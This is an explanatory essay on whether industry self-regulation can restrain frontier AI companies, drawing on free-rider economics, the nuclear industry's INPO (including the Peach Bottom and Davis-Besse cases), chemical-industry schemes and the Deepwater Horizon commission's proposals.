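# Industry self-regulation as a precedent for restraint among AI companies: nuclear power, chemicals and recombinant DNA

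## What industry self-regulation is and why rivals find it hard

In industry self-regulation, firms collectively set rules for themselves and apply them through a body they fund. Advertisers, toy makers, video-game publishers and telephone companies have such schemes. The OECD's survey *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) draws on 23 of them, nearly all meant to protect consumers from misleading claims or bad service. A smaller number of schemes exist because a product or process can kill people, and in those industries competitors have sometimes agreed to accept burdens that no law required.

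Three frontier AI companies, meaning companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are now attempting something similar. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Other fields have tried self-regulation, and their history offers some evidence on whether such a body could restrain its own founders.

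US nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal paper about insuring AI developers, calls the industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation. The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, when the public still associated chemical firms with the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal, India. Members promised to follow safety and environmental codes, but for the first decade they monitored themselves and the association expelled nobody. In 1974 a group of prominent molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. The halt lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California,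 in February 1975, where scientists replaced most of it with graded safety precautions.

### Neighbouring arrangements

A single company's safety policy differs from industry self-regulation, although people often call both "self-regulation". OpenAI or Anthropic can publish a framework for testing its own models and amend it a month later, and no competitor has any standing to object. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models in use, classes such frameworks as self-regulation, along with an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum and the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) distinguishes industry self-regulation, which is collective action to improve a reputation that the members share, from the steps beyond the law that one firm may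 take unilaterally. Lenox's distinction is more useful here because the difficulty lies in binding a rival.

Under government regulation a public authority writes the rules, and a firm that dislikes them cannot resign. Members of a voluntary scheme can.

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) sits between the two. It is a private industry body whose rules bind members by law under the supervision of a government agency. The best-known examples are in American finance, where an SRO's rules for its members become enforceable under federal securities law, according to the clearing company DTCC. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most changes to an SRO's rules, and it may add or remove rules on its own initiative. It can also cancel or reduce penalties the SRO imposes,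 and it can suspend or revoke the SRO's registration if the SRO fails without good reason to enforce the rules on its members. The three AI companies modeled their planned body on one of these organizations, the brokerage regulator FINRA, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. But their plan in September 2026 had no agency above the body, so it would not be an SRO in this sense.

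### Free riding

Suppose five firms each run a safeguard that costs 10 a year. A firm that skips it saves 10 but adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would cost each of the five firms 300. The added risk gives every firm an expected loss of 3. The firm that skips the safeguard therefore expects to gain 7, while the other four expect to lose 3 each. The group's combined expected loss is 15, which is more than the 10 saved.

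But all five firms can make the same calculation. If they all skip the safeguard, the chance of an accident rises by five percentage points. Each firm saves 10 but has an expected loss of 15, which leaves it 5 worse off than if all had kept the safeguard. The table shows one firm's position compared with a year in which nobody skips.

| Other firms that skip | This firm keeps the safeguard | This firm skips |
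|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +7 |
| 1 | −3 | +4 |
| 2 | −6 | +1 |
| 3 | −9 | −2 |
| 4 | −12 | −5 |

Skipping is better by 7 in every row, so a firm has reason to cheat even when it is certain that the other four will keep their word. Economists call this free riding, which means benefiting from other firms' care without paying for one's own. Maitland concluded from this logic in *The Limits of Business Self-Regulation* that business self-regulation had never lived up to its promise, since its benefits are public goods, which markets undersupply.

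The example assumes shared fate, meaning that one firm's accident seriously harms every firm in the industry. Shared fate doesn't reduce the temptation to skip, because a firm would still gain 7 by skipping if its accident hurt only itself. But its competitors would then have no motive to stop it. With shared fate, the other four firms together lose 12 each time one firm skips, so they have a reason to pay for inspectors.

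Lenox doubts that a careful firm can escape the problem by advertising its own record when outsiders cannot measure performance. Outsiders struggle to interpret one firm's figures without comparable figures from the others, and campaigners may even target the firm that disclosed the most, because it has given them something to examine.

Two features of real industries change this calculation: the size of firms and the harm accidents do to outsiders. A firm that stood to lose more than 1,000 in an accident would keep the safeguard out of self-interest, because one per cent of that loss exceeds the 10 it could save by skipping it. Lenox offers a similar explanation for why large chemical producers such as Dow and DuPont stayed in their industry's scheme while other members made little effort. If the accident also cost bystanders 5,000, every skipped safeguard would add 50 of expected harm that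 appears in no firm's accounts, and an industry body serving only its members' interests would not spend money to prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI companies likewise have too little incentive to reduce harm that falls on third parties or is diffuse and hard to trace. A scheme that completely solves the free-rider problem among its members may therefore still do too little to protect everyone else.

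Free riding need not destroy a scheme at once. If four of the five firms keep the safeguard and one skips it, each of the four loses 3 compared with full compliance, which is less than the 5 each would lose if every firm skipped it. The four may tolerate one free rider if each believes that its own departure would end the scheme. If two firms skip the safeguard, the other three lose 6 each and would do better to let the scheme collapse. Lenox reports evidence from the chemical industry of such a core, a critical number of firms that stay in although each would gain by leaving. This arrangement is fragile and depends on what each firm believes about the others.

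### What a penalty has to do

A sanction is a penalty for a member that breaks the rules, such as having the breach revealed to its peers, a higher insurance premium, a fine or expulsion. To deter the skipper in the example, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must exceed the 7 gained from a breach. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty must be more than 14. If they catch one in ten, it must be more than 70. Heavier penalties can therefore substitute for better inspection, and vice versa, up to a point.

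A voluntary scheme reaches that point early, because a member can leave rather than accept a penalty greater than the value of its membership. If membership is worth 12 to a firm and inspectors catch half of all breaches, a fine of 20 deters the firm no more than a fine of 12 would, since its expected loss from a breach is 6 either way.

Some communities punish members more harshly. Lenox mentions New England lobstermen who cut the buoys off the traps of a neighbour who overfishes. But US companies cannot jointly boycott a rival, because antitrust law forbids competitors to combine against one another. Even fines may draw the authorities' attention.

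The sanction may therefore have to come from outside the scheme. The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* (2014) argues that in practice it has come from big customers, who refuse to buy from suppliers that ignore a private standard. Not all of these customers have to refuse, because a supplier cannot afford to lose more than a certain number of them. The article finds that this works only in the narrow set of industries where suppliers also have high fixed costs and thin margins.

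Some sociologists hold that shame, exposure and regular contact among managers can change what firms want, so that formal penalties matter less. Lenox's work on American chemical firms in the early 1990s left him sceptical, but it covers only one industry in one period, and the nuclear utilities are usually cited as evidence for the sociologists' view.

### Who joins, and who stands behind the scheme

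Penalties also affect who signs up. Imagine that membership costs 3 a year in dues, and that the scheme's reputation is worth 2 to a firm with a clean record and 8 to a firm with a poor one. If nobody checks conduct, only the firm with the poor record joins. This is called adverse selection. The worst performers tend to join because they gain most from the scheme's reputation, and over time they damage it for everyone. Lenox describes a comparison of four trade-association programmes, covering more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. In at least one programme the more polluting firms were more likely to join, while in another the cleaner firms were. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who broke the rules. Lenox offers this as a likely cause, but four programmes are too few to establish it.

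Most schemes also have a government backstop, a public authority that can act if the industry body does not. Fear of legislation is a common reason for starting a scheme, and both Lenox and the OECD list it among the motives. But a threat against the whole industry only recreates the free-rider problem on its own, because a firm that stays out benefits from the absence of new laws as much as the members do. The threat has to apply to individual firms. The OECD found such arrangements in financial services, where a government can make membership a condition of an operating licence and revoke the licence of a firm that defies the scheme, so a firm can leave the scheme only if it also leaves the business.

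### Four questions for any scheme

The example suggests what to ask of any such regime, whether it covers reactors, solvents or AI models.

1. Who is bound? Four firms out of five may be enough to keep a scheme alive, while three may not.
2. Who can see a breach? It may be only the firm itself. It may be its competitors, through peer evaluation, in which a team that includes rivals' staff inspects the firm. Or it may be an auditor who belongs neither to the firm nor to the industry body, which is third-party certification.
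3. What does a breach cost the firm, allowing for the chance that nobody notices and for the option of leaving?
4. What are firms asked to give up?

The OECD gives a similar list of what decides success: the strength of the commitments, how much of the industry they cover, whether participants adhere to them and what happens when they do not. Its evidence is limited, because most of its case studies had no independent evaluation and it left out areas where self-regulation had failed. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which draws on comparisons across industries, puts direct sanctions first and impartial checking second, and adds that a scheme needs a forum for changing its rules as it grows.

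The second question already arises for AI. *Beyond Training* rates three governance mechanisms as blocked under pure self-regulation, because each needs a trusted third party to make a company's attestations credible. It grants that a consortium could create such a party by accrediting laboratories or independent auditors, but counts that as a different arrangement.

### Working safely and working more slowly

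The fourth question separates two kinds of rule. A safety standard governs how a firm does its work, for example by requiring it to test a valve every month or report an accident within a day. A restraint on pace governs how fast the work goes, or whether it goes on at all. The strict form is a moratorium, an agreed halt to a defined kind of work until stated conditions are met. A milder form, much discussed in AI, is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI without stopping it.

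Competitors find it harder to keep an agreement to slow down than an agreement to adopt a safeguard. The safeguard in the example cost each firm 10 whatever its rivals did. Suppose instead that all five firms agree to pause a product, and that one firm could take 60 worth of business from the other four by secretly continuing. After subtracting its expected accident loss of 3, that firm gains 57 by cheating. If cheating is detected half the time, the penalty must exceed 114 to deter it, compared with 14 for the safeguard. A firm also gains more by cheating when more of its rivals keep to the pause, and if they all do, it has the market to itself.

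The line between safety standards and limits on speed is not perfectly sharp, since a rule that no company may release a model until it has passed certain tests also slows any company whose model fails. Still, the AI proposals of 2026 fall fairly clearly on one side or the other. According to press reports that Stan summarises, the planned body would write rules on pre-release testing, on how companies report safety incidents and on who may act as an outside auditor. None of these limits how fast a company may build the next model. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed by late July, is about speed. Fortune (2026) reported that its signatories ask the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development should that become necessary.

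The precedents divide in the same way. Nuclear utilities kept generating electricity under INPO, and chemical firms kept making chemicals under Responsible Care. Only the biologists stopped work, and most of them were academics with no product to lose.

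## The case that rivals can police each other: nuclear utilities and INPO

In the 1950s, promoters of the American nuclear industry already believed that one accident could destroy it or set it back many years, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010). But for decades each utility ran its reactors in its own way and had no say in how the others ran theirs. That began to change within a year of the accident at Three Mile Island.

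### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to find out why. The Kemeny Commission blamed the accident mainly on "people-related problems and not equipment problems", as Physics Today reported in *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*.

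One of those problems was training. The plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, had trained its control-room staff to the standard required by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Kemeny Commission judged that standard shallow and inadequate for responding to the accident, according to Time's *Energy* (1979).

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) therefore asked the government to write stricter rules. It also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", because meeting a regulation does not guarantee safety.

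The utilities founded INPO as a non-profit in December 1979, two months after the Kemeny Commission reported, and filled its board mostly with their own chief executives. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) calls this unusual because the utilities oversaw INPO together but also gave it the authority to press any one of them to change. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, according to a 2011 industry presentation at the think tank CSIS, but a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

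American utilities had a great deal of money at stake. They ordered 237 nuclear plants between 1965 and 1978, and the industry cancelled 97 and lost billions of dollars, according to *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* by Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO.

### Rees's explanation

The best-known account of why utilities accepted this is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title describes their position after Three Mile Island, when every company's future depended on the conduct of the worst operator. Rees calls INPO's approach communitarian regulation. It combines an industrial morality, or shared idea of what a responsible nuclear operator does, with communal pressure from other members on any company that falls short. Together, he argues, these institutionalize responsibility, so that managers come to treat professional conduct and learning from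 other plants' mistakes as ordinary parts of the job, whether or not an inspector is due.

In 1985, for example, INPO's evaluators criticized managers at one plant for spending too little time watching and coaching their staff. They were asking whether the managers behaved as good managers should, whereas a government inspector would normally ask whether the plant had complied with its licence.

If Rees is right, a self-regulation scheme can work with weak formal penalties because its members mostly stop wanting to cheat. This is hard to test with INPO because its members faced both embarrassment in front of their peers and heavy costs that outsiders could impose, usually at the same time.

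### How INPO inspects its members

INPO's routine begins with stations reporting how individual components perform, how much power they produced over the month and how many unplanned events they had. A utility can then compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, INPO's executive vice president for industry strategy, said that all the stations INPO deals with, including some abroad, had reported the same data for about three years. INPO sorts the stations into four categories by how closely it monitors them. Just under 70 per cent were in the least monitored category, and INPO wants 90 per cent there by 2030. It also writes reports on equipment failures and human errors so that other stations can avoid them.

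The most detailed public description of the inspections comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, INPO evaluated each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, and another third were industry staff on loan for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peer evaluators who came for that one inspection and could not be employees of the utility being inspected.

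An evaluation took five or six weeks. The team spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the site watching maintenance work and testing operators in a simulator, and a week or two writing its report and going over it with INPO's president. The team didn't use a checklist, because INPO thought one would encourage plants to aim for bare compliance. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that the process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

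This takes staff whom the utilities respect. INPO matches industry salaries, which a government agency usually cannot do. In 2010 its budget was $99 million, or nearly $1 million for each of the 104 reactors then operating, and its members paid according to how many reactors they owned. It employed about 400 people, including some 60 on loan. In January 2026 it had 300 staff and about 60 people on loan, according to Gallier.

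After the evaluation, INPO graded the site from 1 (the best) to 5. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, about 40 per cent of sites received a 1 and 40 to 50 per cent a 2. Another 10 to 15 per cent, or roughly seven to ten sites nationwide, received a 3 or a 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

INPO shared the grades with competitors but not with the public. Each year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities and read out every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, a grade that a former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award. The Deepwater Horizon commission quotes one chief executive as saying that the closed session focused the attention of the industry's entire leadership on whoever was doing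 badly.

The industry also helps the companies whose bad grades embarrass their chief executives in the closed session. When INPO's reviewers find a serious gap, they document it and its causes as an "area for improvement", and the station has to plan a remedy. INPO checks progress more often at weak plants, and other utilities may lend staff to help fix the problems.

Training has a separate procedure, the only part of INPO's work that Place describes as directly tied to NRC regulation. The National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides every six years whether to renew the accreditation of a utility's training programmes. Five members sit on each case, and three must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The NRC checks each year that the process still satisfies its training rule, so accreditation helps a utility meet a legal duty.

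If a plant fails to improve, INPO writes to the utility's chief executive, meets him privately and, as a last step, takes the matter to the board of directors. It cannot fine a utility or close a reactor. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, found that INPO had no legal authority over utilities.

### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

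Peach Bottom is the usual proof that INPO can nevertheless discipline a member. Philadelphia Electric ran and partly owned the Pennsylvania plant, which had two working reactors. The case is unusually well documented. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out its history in a twelve-page letter to the company's board on 11 January 1988, and the company's president, John Austin (1988), sent a copy to the NRC.

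INPO's evaluators had found declining performance in December 1984. They told Philadelphia Electric's two most senior executives that managers were unwilling to confront poor work and that many of the faults were old. INPO returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards at the station were "unacceptably low". In April 1986 INPO sent a small team to check progress, and Pate met the two executives privately after operators mishandled the reactor's control rods. In October 1986 the grade improved to a 4.

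INPO did not get the plant closed during these two years. By 2011, according to the Deepwater Horizon commission, a grade of 5 would trigger a shutdown. At Peach Bottom, however, nearly fifteen months passed between INPO's presentation of its findings and the NRC's order to shut down. The NRC was no quicker to act than INPO, although it had imposed three fines on the company in 1983 and 1984 and criticized the management in much the same terms as INPO in June 1986. The NRC's chairman met the company's chief executive that November.

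The breakthrough came from six engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired from General Electric in late 1986 and put on the shifts to make the operators more professional. They first complained to management about how the operators behaved. When that achieved nothing, they went to the NRC, which ordered both reactors to shut down on 31 March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

The Deepwater Horizon commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but in his own letter Pate attributed the order to reports of sleeping operators and wrote that the engineers had blown the whistle. INPO's earlier warnings may have made the NRC more willing to believe those reports. However, INPO's inspectors had visited repeatedly without discovering how bad things were, possibly because operators who slept on the night shift could stay awake while 20 visitors were on the site.

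INPO had more influence once the reactors were idle. At the chief executive's request, it formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. The company sent the NRC a recovery plan in August 1987 without letting the panel review it properly. Pate told a committee of the board that the plan left the company's approach to managing nuclear plants unchanged and that any improvement was unlikely to last. In September, INPO's evaluators found many of the same problems and gave the plant another rating of 5. When INPO presented its findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized.

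In December the company refused to show INPO its internal investigation, and relented only after Pate insisted that a safety organization had a right to know the facts. Witnesses in the investigation said that everyone in the control room had once been asleep, and that operators had played video games and fought with rubber bands.

In his letter of January 1988, Pate blamed corporate management. Operators and supervisors at the plant had lost their jobs, he wrote, while nobody at headquarters appeared to have faced any consequences. He called the operators' conduct an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. INPO also asked the company to give copies of the letter to the NRC's leaders, the plant's other owners and the utilities' mutual insurer. Unlike INPO, the NRC could keep the reactors shut and the insurer could reconsider the company's cover.

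Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The Deepwater Horizon commission reports that several top executives eventually lost their jobs. The company gave the NRC a comprehensive response in April, after what the NRC called considerable prodding by itself and other outside organizations. Later that year the government imposed the largest civil penalty any utility licensee had yet faced, the NRC (1988) told a Pennsylvania official.

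People in the industry concluded from Peach Bottom that INPO had power, and it did help to remove the leaders of a large company. But their removal came just over three years after the first warning, and for more than two of those years INPO relied on the private pressure that Rees emphasizes. The chief executive remained defensive despite bad grades, stern letters and visits. He and his colleagues lost their freedom of action once two reactors were idle, they needed the regulator's permission to restart them, and the board had read Pate's conclusions. Peach Bottom is therefore better evidence for peer pressure combined with government power than for peer pressure alone.

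### What stood behind INPO

The NRC is INPO's government backstop. It licenses every plant and can fine or close it, so a utility that defied INPO would still have to deal with the regulator. At the time of the Deepwater Horizon commission's study, INPO's leaders met the NRC four times a year, and INPO told the agency when it found serious problems at a plant. Since 1990, the NRC's inspectors at each site have had to read INPO's reports. They may not base regulatory action on a report, but they must check that the utility has disclosed any significant safety issue the report raises.

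The NRC has also relied on INPO to reduce its own work. In 1981 it sent special teams to examine the management of ten plants. GAO found that it cut this to between three and six plants a year after INPO began similar evaluations. In 2025 the NRC presented a plan to cut the procedures in its basic inspection programme from 47 to 30, and Nieh has defended a reduction in plant inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. But pressure from the regulator is one reason self-regulation works, and reducing oversight may weaken that pressure. Philadelphia Electric's executives listened to INPO most closely when the NRC had closed their plant.

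Insurance gives members another reason to cooperate. Utilities insure their own plants against damage and lost output through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). The Deepwater Horizon commission found that NEIL saw INPO's grades at least once a year and charged lower premiums to sites with good ones. NEIL also required each utility either to belong to INPO or to show how it would obtain equivalent oversight. No utility had ever tried the alternative, and if one had left INPO, NEIL's board would quickly have discussed ending its cover. In other voluntary schemes, the threat of members leaving limits penalties. That threat is much weaker at INPO, because a utility that resigned to escape a bad grade could be left with an uninsured reactor.

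A different arrangement, the Price-Anderson Act, covers harm to the public. Each operator buys private liability insurance, which pays first. If the damage exceeds that coverage, the owners of all the reactors pay the next part through retrospective premiums, which are charged only after an accident and capped by law for each reactor. Suppose an accident at one of today's 95 commercial reactors caused $950 million of damage beyond what the private insurance covered. The owners would owe $10 million for each reactor, so a company with ten reactors would pay $100 million for an accident at another company's reactor.

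In an essay on insurance and AI, Reddy argues that utilities set up INPO partly because of this exposure. It surely gives them a reason to care about one another's plants, but the timing suggests that it was not enough. Congress introduced retrospective premiums in 1975, and the utilities founded INPO only after Three Mile Island. In 1991, GAO found that the liability insurers did not receive INPO's reports, although NEIL did. The Act also limits what an operator has to pay after a catastrophe, which by itself weakens the motive for care.

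The utilities of 1979 also had the advantage of seldom competing for customers. Most were local monopolies that sold electricity at prices set by state regulators. A utility in Georgia lost nothing by telling one in Illinois how it had fixed a pump, and the two probably used similar equipment, since American reactors follow a few designs. Utilities could let another utility's engineers walk through the plant for two weeks without revealing anything commercially valuable.

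Safety was also in companies' financial interest more often in nuclear power than in many industries. Place told Camacho that restarting a plant after even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A utility that maintains its pumps well enough to avoid such shutdowns earns more money, so part of what INPO asks for pays for itself, and utilities are less tempted to free ride.

### The evidence that it made plants safer

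American nuclear plants have become much more reliable since 1979. The Deepwater Horizon commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns a year, and a collective radiation accident rate a sixth as high as in the 1980s. For 2025, the government rated 90 of 95 reactors in the best of five categories, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). Place says the industry has also beaten INPO's annual targets for reducing events that could lead to something worse.

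These trends cannot show how much of the improvement came from INPO. The NRC tightened its own rules after the same accident, at about the time INPO began its work. Operators also gained decades of experience, and owners closed some troubled plants, which raised the average performance of the rest. INPO's effect is very hard to measure because every nuclear utility joined, leaving researchers no similar utilities outside it for comparison.

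Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to get round this problem in a 1998 study. By Camacho's account, they modelled INPO's effects on the country's reactors 19 years after its founding and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, even when INPO had acted for safety reasons. This supports the idea that INPO's standards partly pay for themselves. But the results are only as reliable as the researchers' assumptions about how INPO's activities affect a plant, because nobody could observe how the same plants would have performed without INPO.

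Better data exist on whether competition undermines safety. From the late 1990s, several states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies whose revenue depended on market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) tested this by comparing changes in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept.

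Economists call this method difference-in-differences. In an invented example, unsafe events fall from 10 to 6 a year at the sold reactors and from 10 to 8 at the others. Events at the sold reactors would probably have fallen by 2 anyway, so the estimated effect of the sale is the additional fall of 2. This estimate depends on the assumption that, without the sale, events would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

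Hausman found that after the sales, safety improved and the reactors generated more electricity. The safety measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement actions by the NRC. Such events are rare, and Hausman's summary published by LSE (2014) describes the individual estimates as noisy, though similar under different statistical assumptions. The likely reason for the result is that a company selling at market prices loses income whenever an incident stops its reactor. Hausman put the conclusion more cautiously in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), writing that safety had not declined and might have improved.

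Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the effect of deregulation on unplanned emergency shutdowns, correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant if they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The improvement therefore remains in dispute, but neither side found that safety got worse.

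Hausman's study does not measure INPO's effect either, because sold and unsold reactors both remained under INPO and the NRC. It does suggest that the system did not need sheltered monopolies to survive. About half of the reactors moved into competitive markets without a visible loss of safety, and every American utility with a nuclear plant still belonged to INPO in 2026, though several reactor startups were hesitating to join. However, the new owners competed on the price of electricity, not on who could build a new kind of reactor first. They also inherited an INPO that was already about 20 years old, so their experience is weak evidence about whether fierce competitors could have founded it.

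### The argument over secrecy

INPO does not publish its plant evaluations or grades. Its officials told GAO that publication would make employees less frank with inspectors and utilities more defensive. A company that had to answer publicly for every fault might focus on meeting the legal minimum, whereas INPO wants to hear about problems that break no law. The argument is plausible because evaluators learn much of what they find out from people describing their own plant's mistakes.

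But the arrangement has also kept safety information from the public. The NRC normally issues a public notice to warn plants about a common fault. GAO found that over two years the agency had dropped about twelve such notices because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC issued about 90 a year in that period, so it dropped roughly one in sixteen. In one case, NRC staff abandoned a draft notice about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants after INPO sent out its own report. Every utility knew about the valves, but people living near the plants had no public notice that other plants might have the same fault. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had done.

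INPO began sharing its reports with the NRC in 1982, and in 1984 the agency refused to release them under the Freedom of Information Act, as Judge Edwards recounts in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1991). A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued to obtain them. A district court ruled for the NRC twice, and an appeals court reversed it both times, according to the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1991).

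The full appeals court then reheard the case and in August 1992 decided for the NRC. It held that the government may withhold commercial information that a company provides voluntarily and would not usually make public, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). The ruling allowed INPO to keep sharing its reports with the NRC without having to give them to its critics.

The secrecy also protects INPO from scrutiny. Independent researchers cannot systematically check whether plants with poor grades later have more accidents, or whether INPO's evaluators are easier on large members. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticized INPO for inspecting some plants with too little rigour, and has asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Outsiders can do little to settle that argument without the reports. They know the details of Peach Bottom only because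 INPO considered the case serious enough to send its findings outside the company.

### Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. Nuclear Engineering International reported that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of carbon steel and reached the stainless steel lining. The lining held and no accident followed. In 2004, GAO described the damage as the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

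An NRC inspection team found that signs of the corrosion went back at least to 1998 and that the owner, FirstEnergy, had missed several chances to notice them. INPO evaluated plants about every two years, so its evaluators had probably visited Davis-Besse at least once before the damage was discovered. The government did no better, since the NRC had let the plant postpone a shutdown for the inspection that would have revealed the damage.

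According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a task force that reviewed the incident concluded that the NRC, the owner and the nuclear industry had all failed to follow up on the lessons of earlier operating experience. Two similar cases had occurred in 1987. Passing on such lessons is one of INPO's main purposes, and it should suffer less from free riding than the rest of the system, since a warning takes the sender almost no effort.

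Davis-Besse had already exposed a weakness in inspections that concentrate on management. In the summer of 1984 an NRC team examined how the plant's managers controlled their work, but missed the potential for a series of equipment failures that later disabled the system feeding water to the steam generators. The NRC afterwards replaced that kind of inspection with one that also looked at the hardware. INPO's evaluations resembled the older kind, although NRC staff told GAO that INPO's were more comprehensive. An evaluator who is good at judging managers may still miss a corroded lid, particularly if the managers haven't noticed it.

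INPO responded by restating the industry's morality, much as one would expect from Rees's account. Its staff worked with an industry advisory group on *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004), which names Davis-Besse alongside Three Mile Island as an event that changed how people at nuclear plants think about safety. The known penalties came from the government. The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, according to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, and the plant stayed shut until the company had replaced the lid and changed how it managed safety.

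## Attempts to copy INPO: offshore drilling, reactors abroad and proposals for AI

INPO works through four mechanisms: engineers from other companies inspect a plant, chief executives hear its grade in front of their peers, an insurer takes the grade into account, and a regulator can close the reactor. All four operate at every American plant, so nobody can tell from the American record alone which matter most. The copies of INPO offer some evidence, because each had some of these features and lacked others.

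### What the Deepwater Horizon commission wanted

On 20 April 2010 an oil well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 workers and destroying the Deepwater Horizon rig. In its final report in January 2011, the presidential commission that investigated the spill concluded that regulation would not be enough and that the oil industry also had to police itself, as Snow reported in *Spill panel*. The commission developed this idea in *Changing Business as Usual*, the chapter that also describes INPO's inspections.

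Companies had reported losing control of a well 79 times in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in US waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies drilled in both places. The commission took this as a sign that the danger came more from the industry's culture and regulation than from drilling itself.

It thought oil companies had much in common with the utilities of 1979. They were rich enough to pay for a serious inspectorate, and the spill had shown that the whole industry's reputation depended on its worst performers. The government also had, if anything, more power over them than over utilities. The public owns the oil beneath the outer continental shelf, the federal seabed off the American coast, so officials could require companies to join a safety institute before drilling there, and no company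 could then have escaped the institute by resigning.

But oil companies differed from utilities in ways that made inspection harder. Utilities ran reactors of a few designs at fixed sites, whereas exploration rigs move around and drill into different rock each year. Oil producers range from global corporations to small independents, and all rely on contractors. At BP's well, Transocean ran the rig and Halliburton supplied the cement, and both made serious mistakes. The commission therefore wanted the institute's members to hold their contractors to the institute's rules.

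Executives would also need assurance that cooperating on safety would not lead to antitrust claims. Michael Bromwich, then head of the federal offshore regulator, warned that inspections could reveal companies' technical secrets. The commission pointed out that the nuclear industry had also been fragmented before Three Mile Island. That is a fair answer to the worry about fragmentation but not to the one about trade secrets, since utilities had few of them.

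The commission's firmest advice was to keep the new institute independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association. API wrote many of the technical standards that the government adopted as regulations, and it was also the industry's principal lobbyist. One industry representative told the commission that API's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could easily reach. API had also fought for years against a proposal to require every company to have a safety and environmental management system (SEMS), a formal system for identifying and controlling hazards, although many of the companies already worked under similar rules in the North Sea.

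API rejected the commission's diagnosis. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, API said a single incident should not cast doubt on the whole industry. Utilities had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from Three Mile Island. Companies have little reason to pay for inspectors if they don't believe that an accident at one of them will hurt the rest.

The commission had in mind inspectors like INPO's. Permanent staff, joined by engineers on loan from oil companies, would audit each member, starting with the riskiest wells because there were too many to visit at once. Companies would report their scores to their own boards and insurers.

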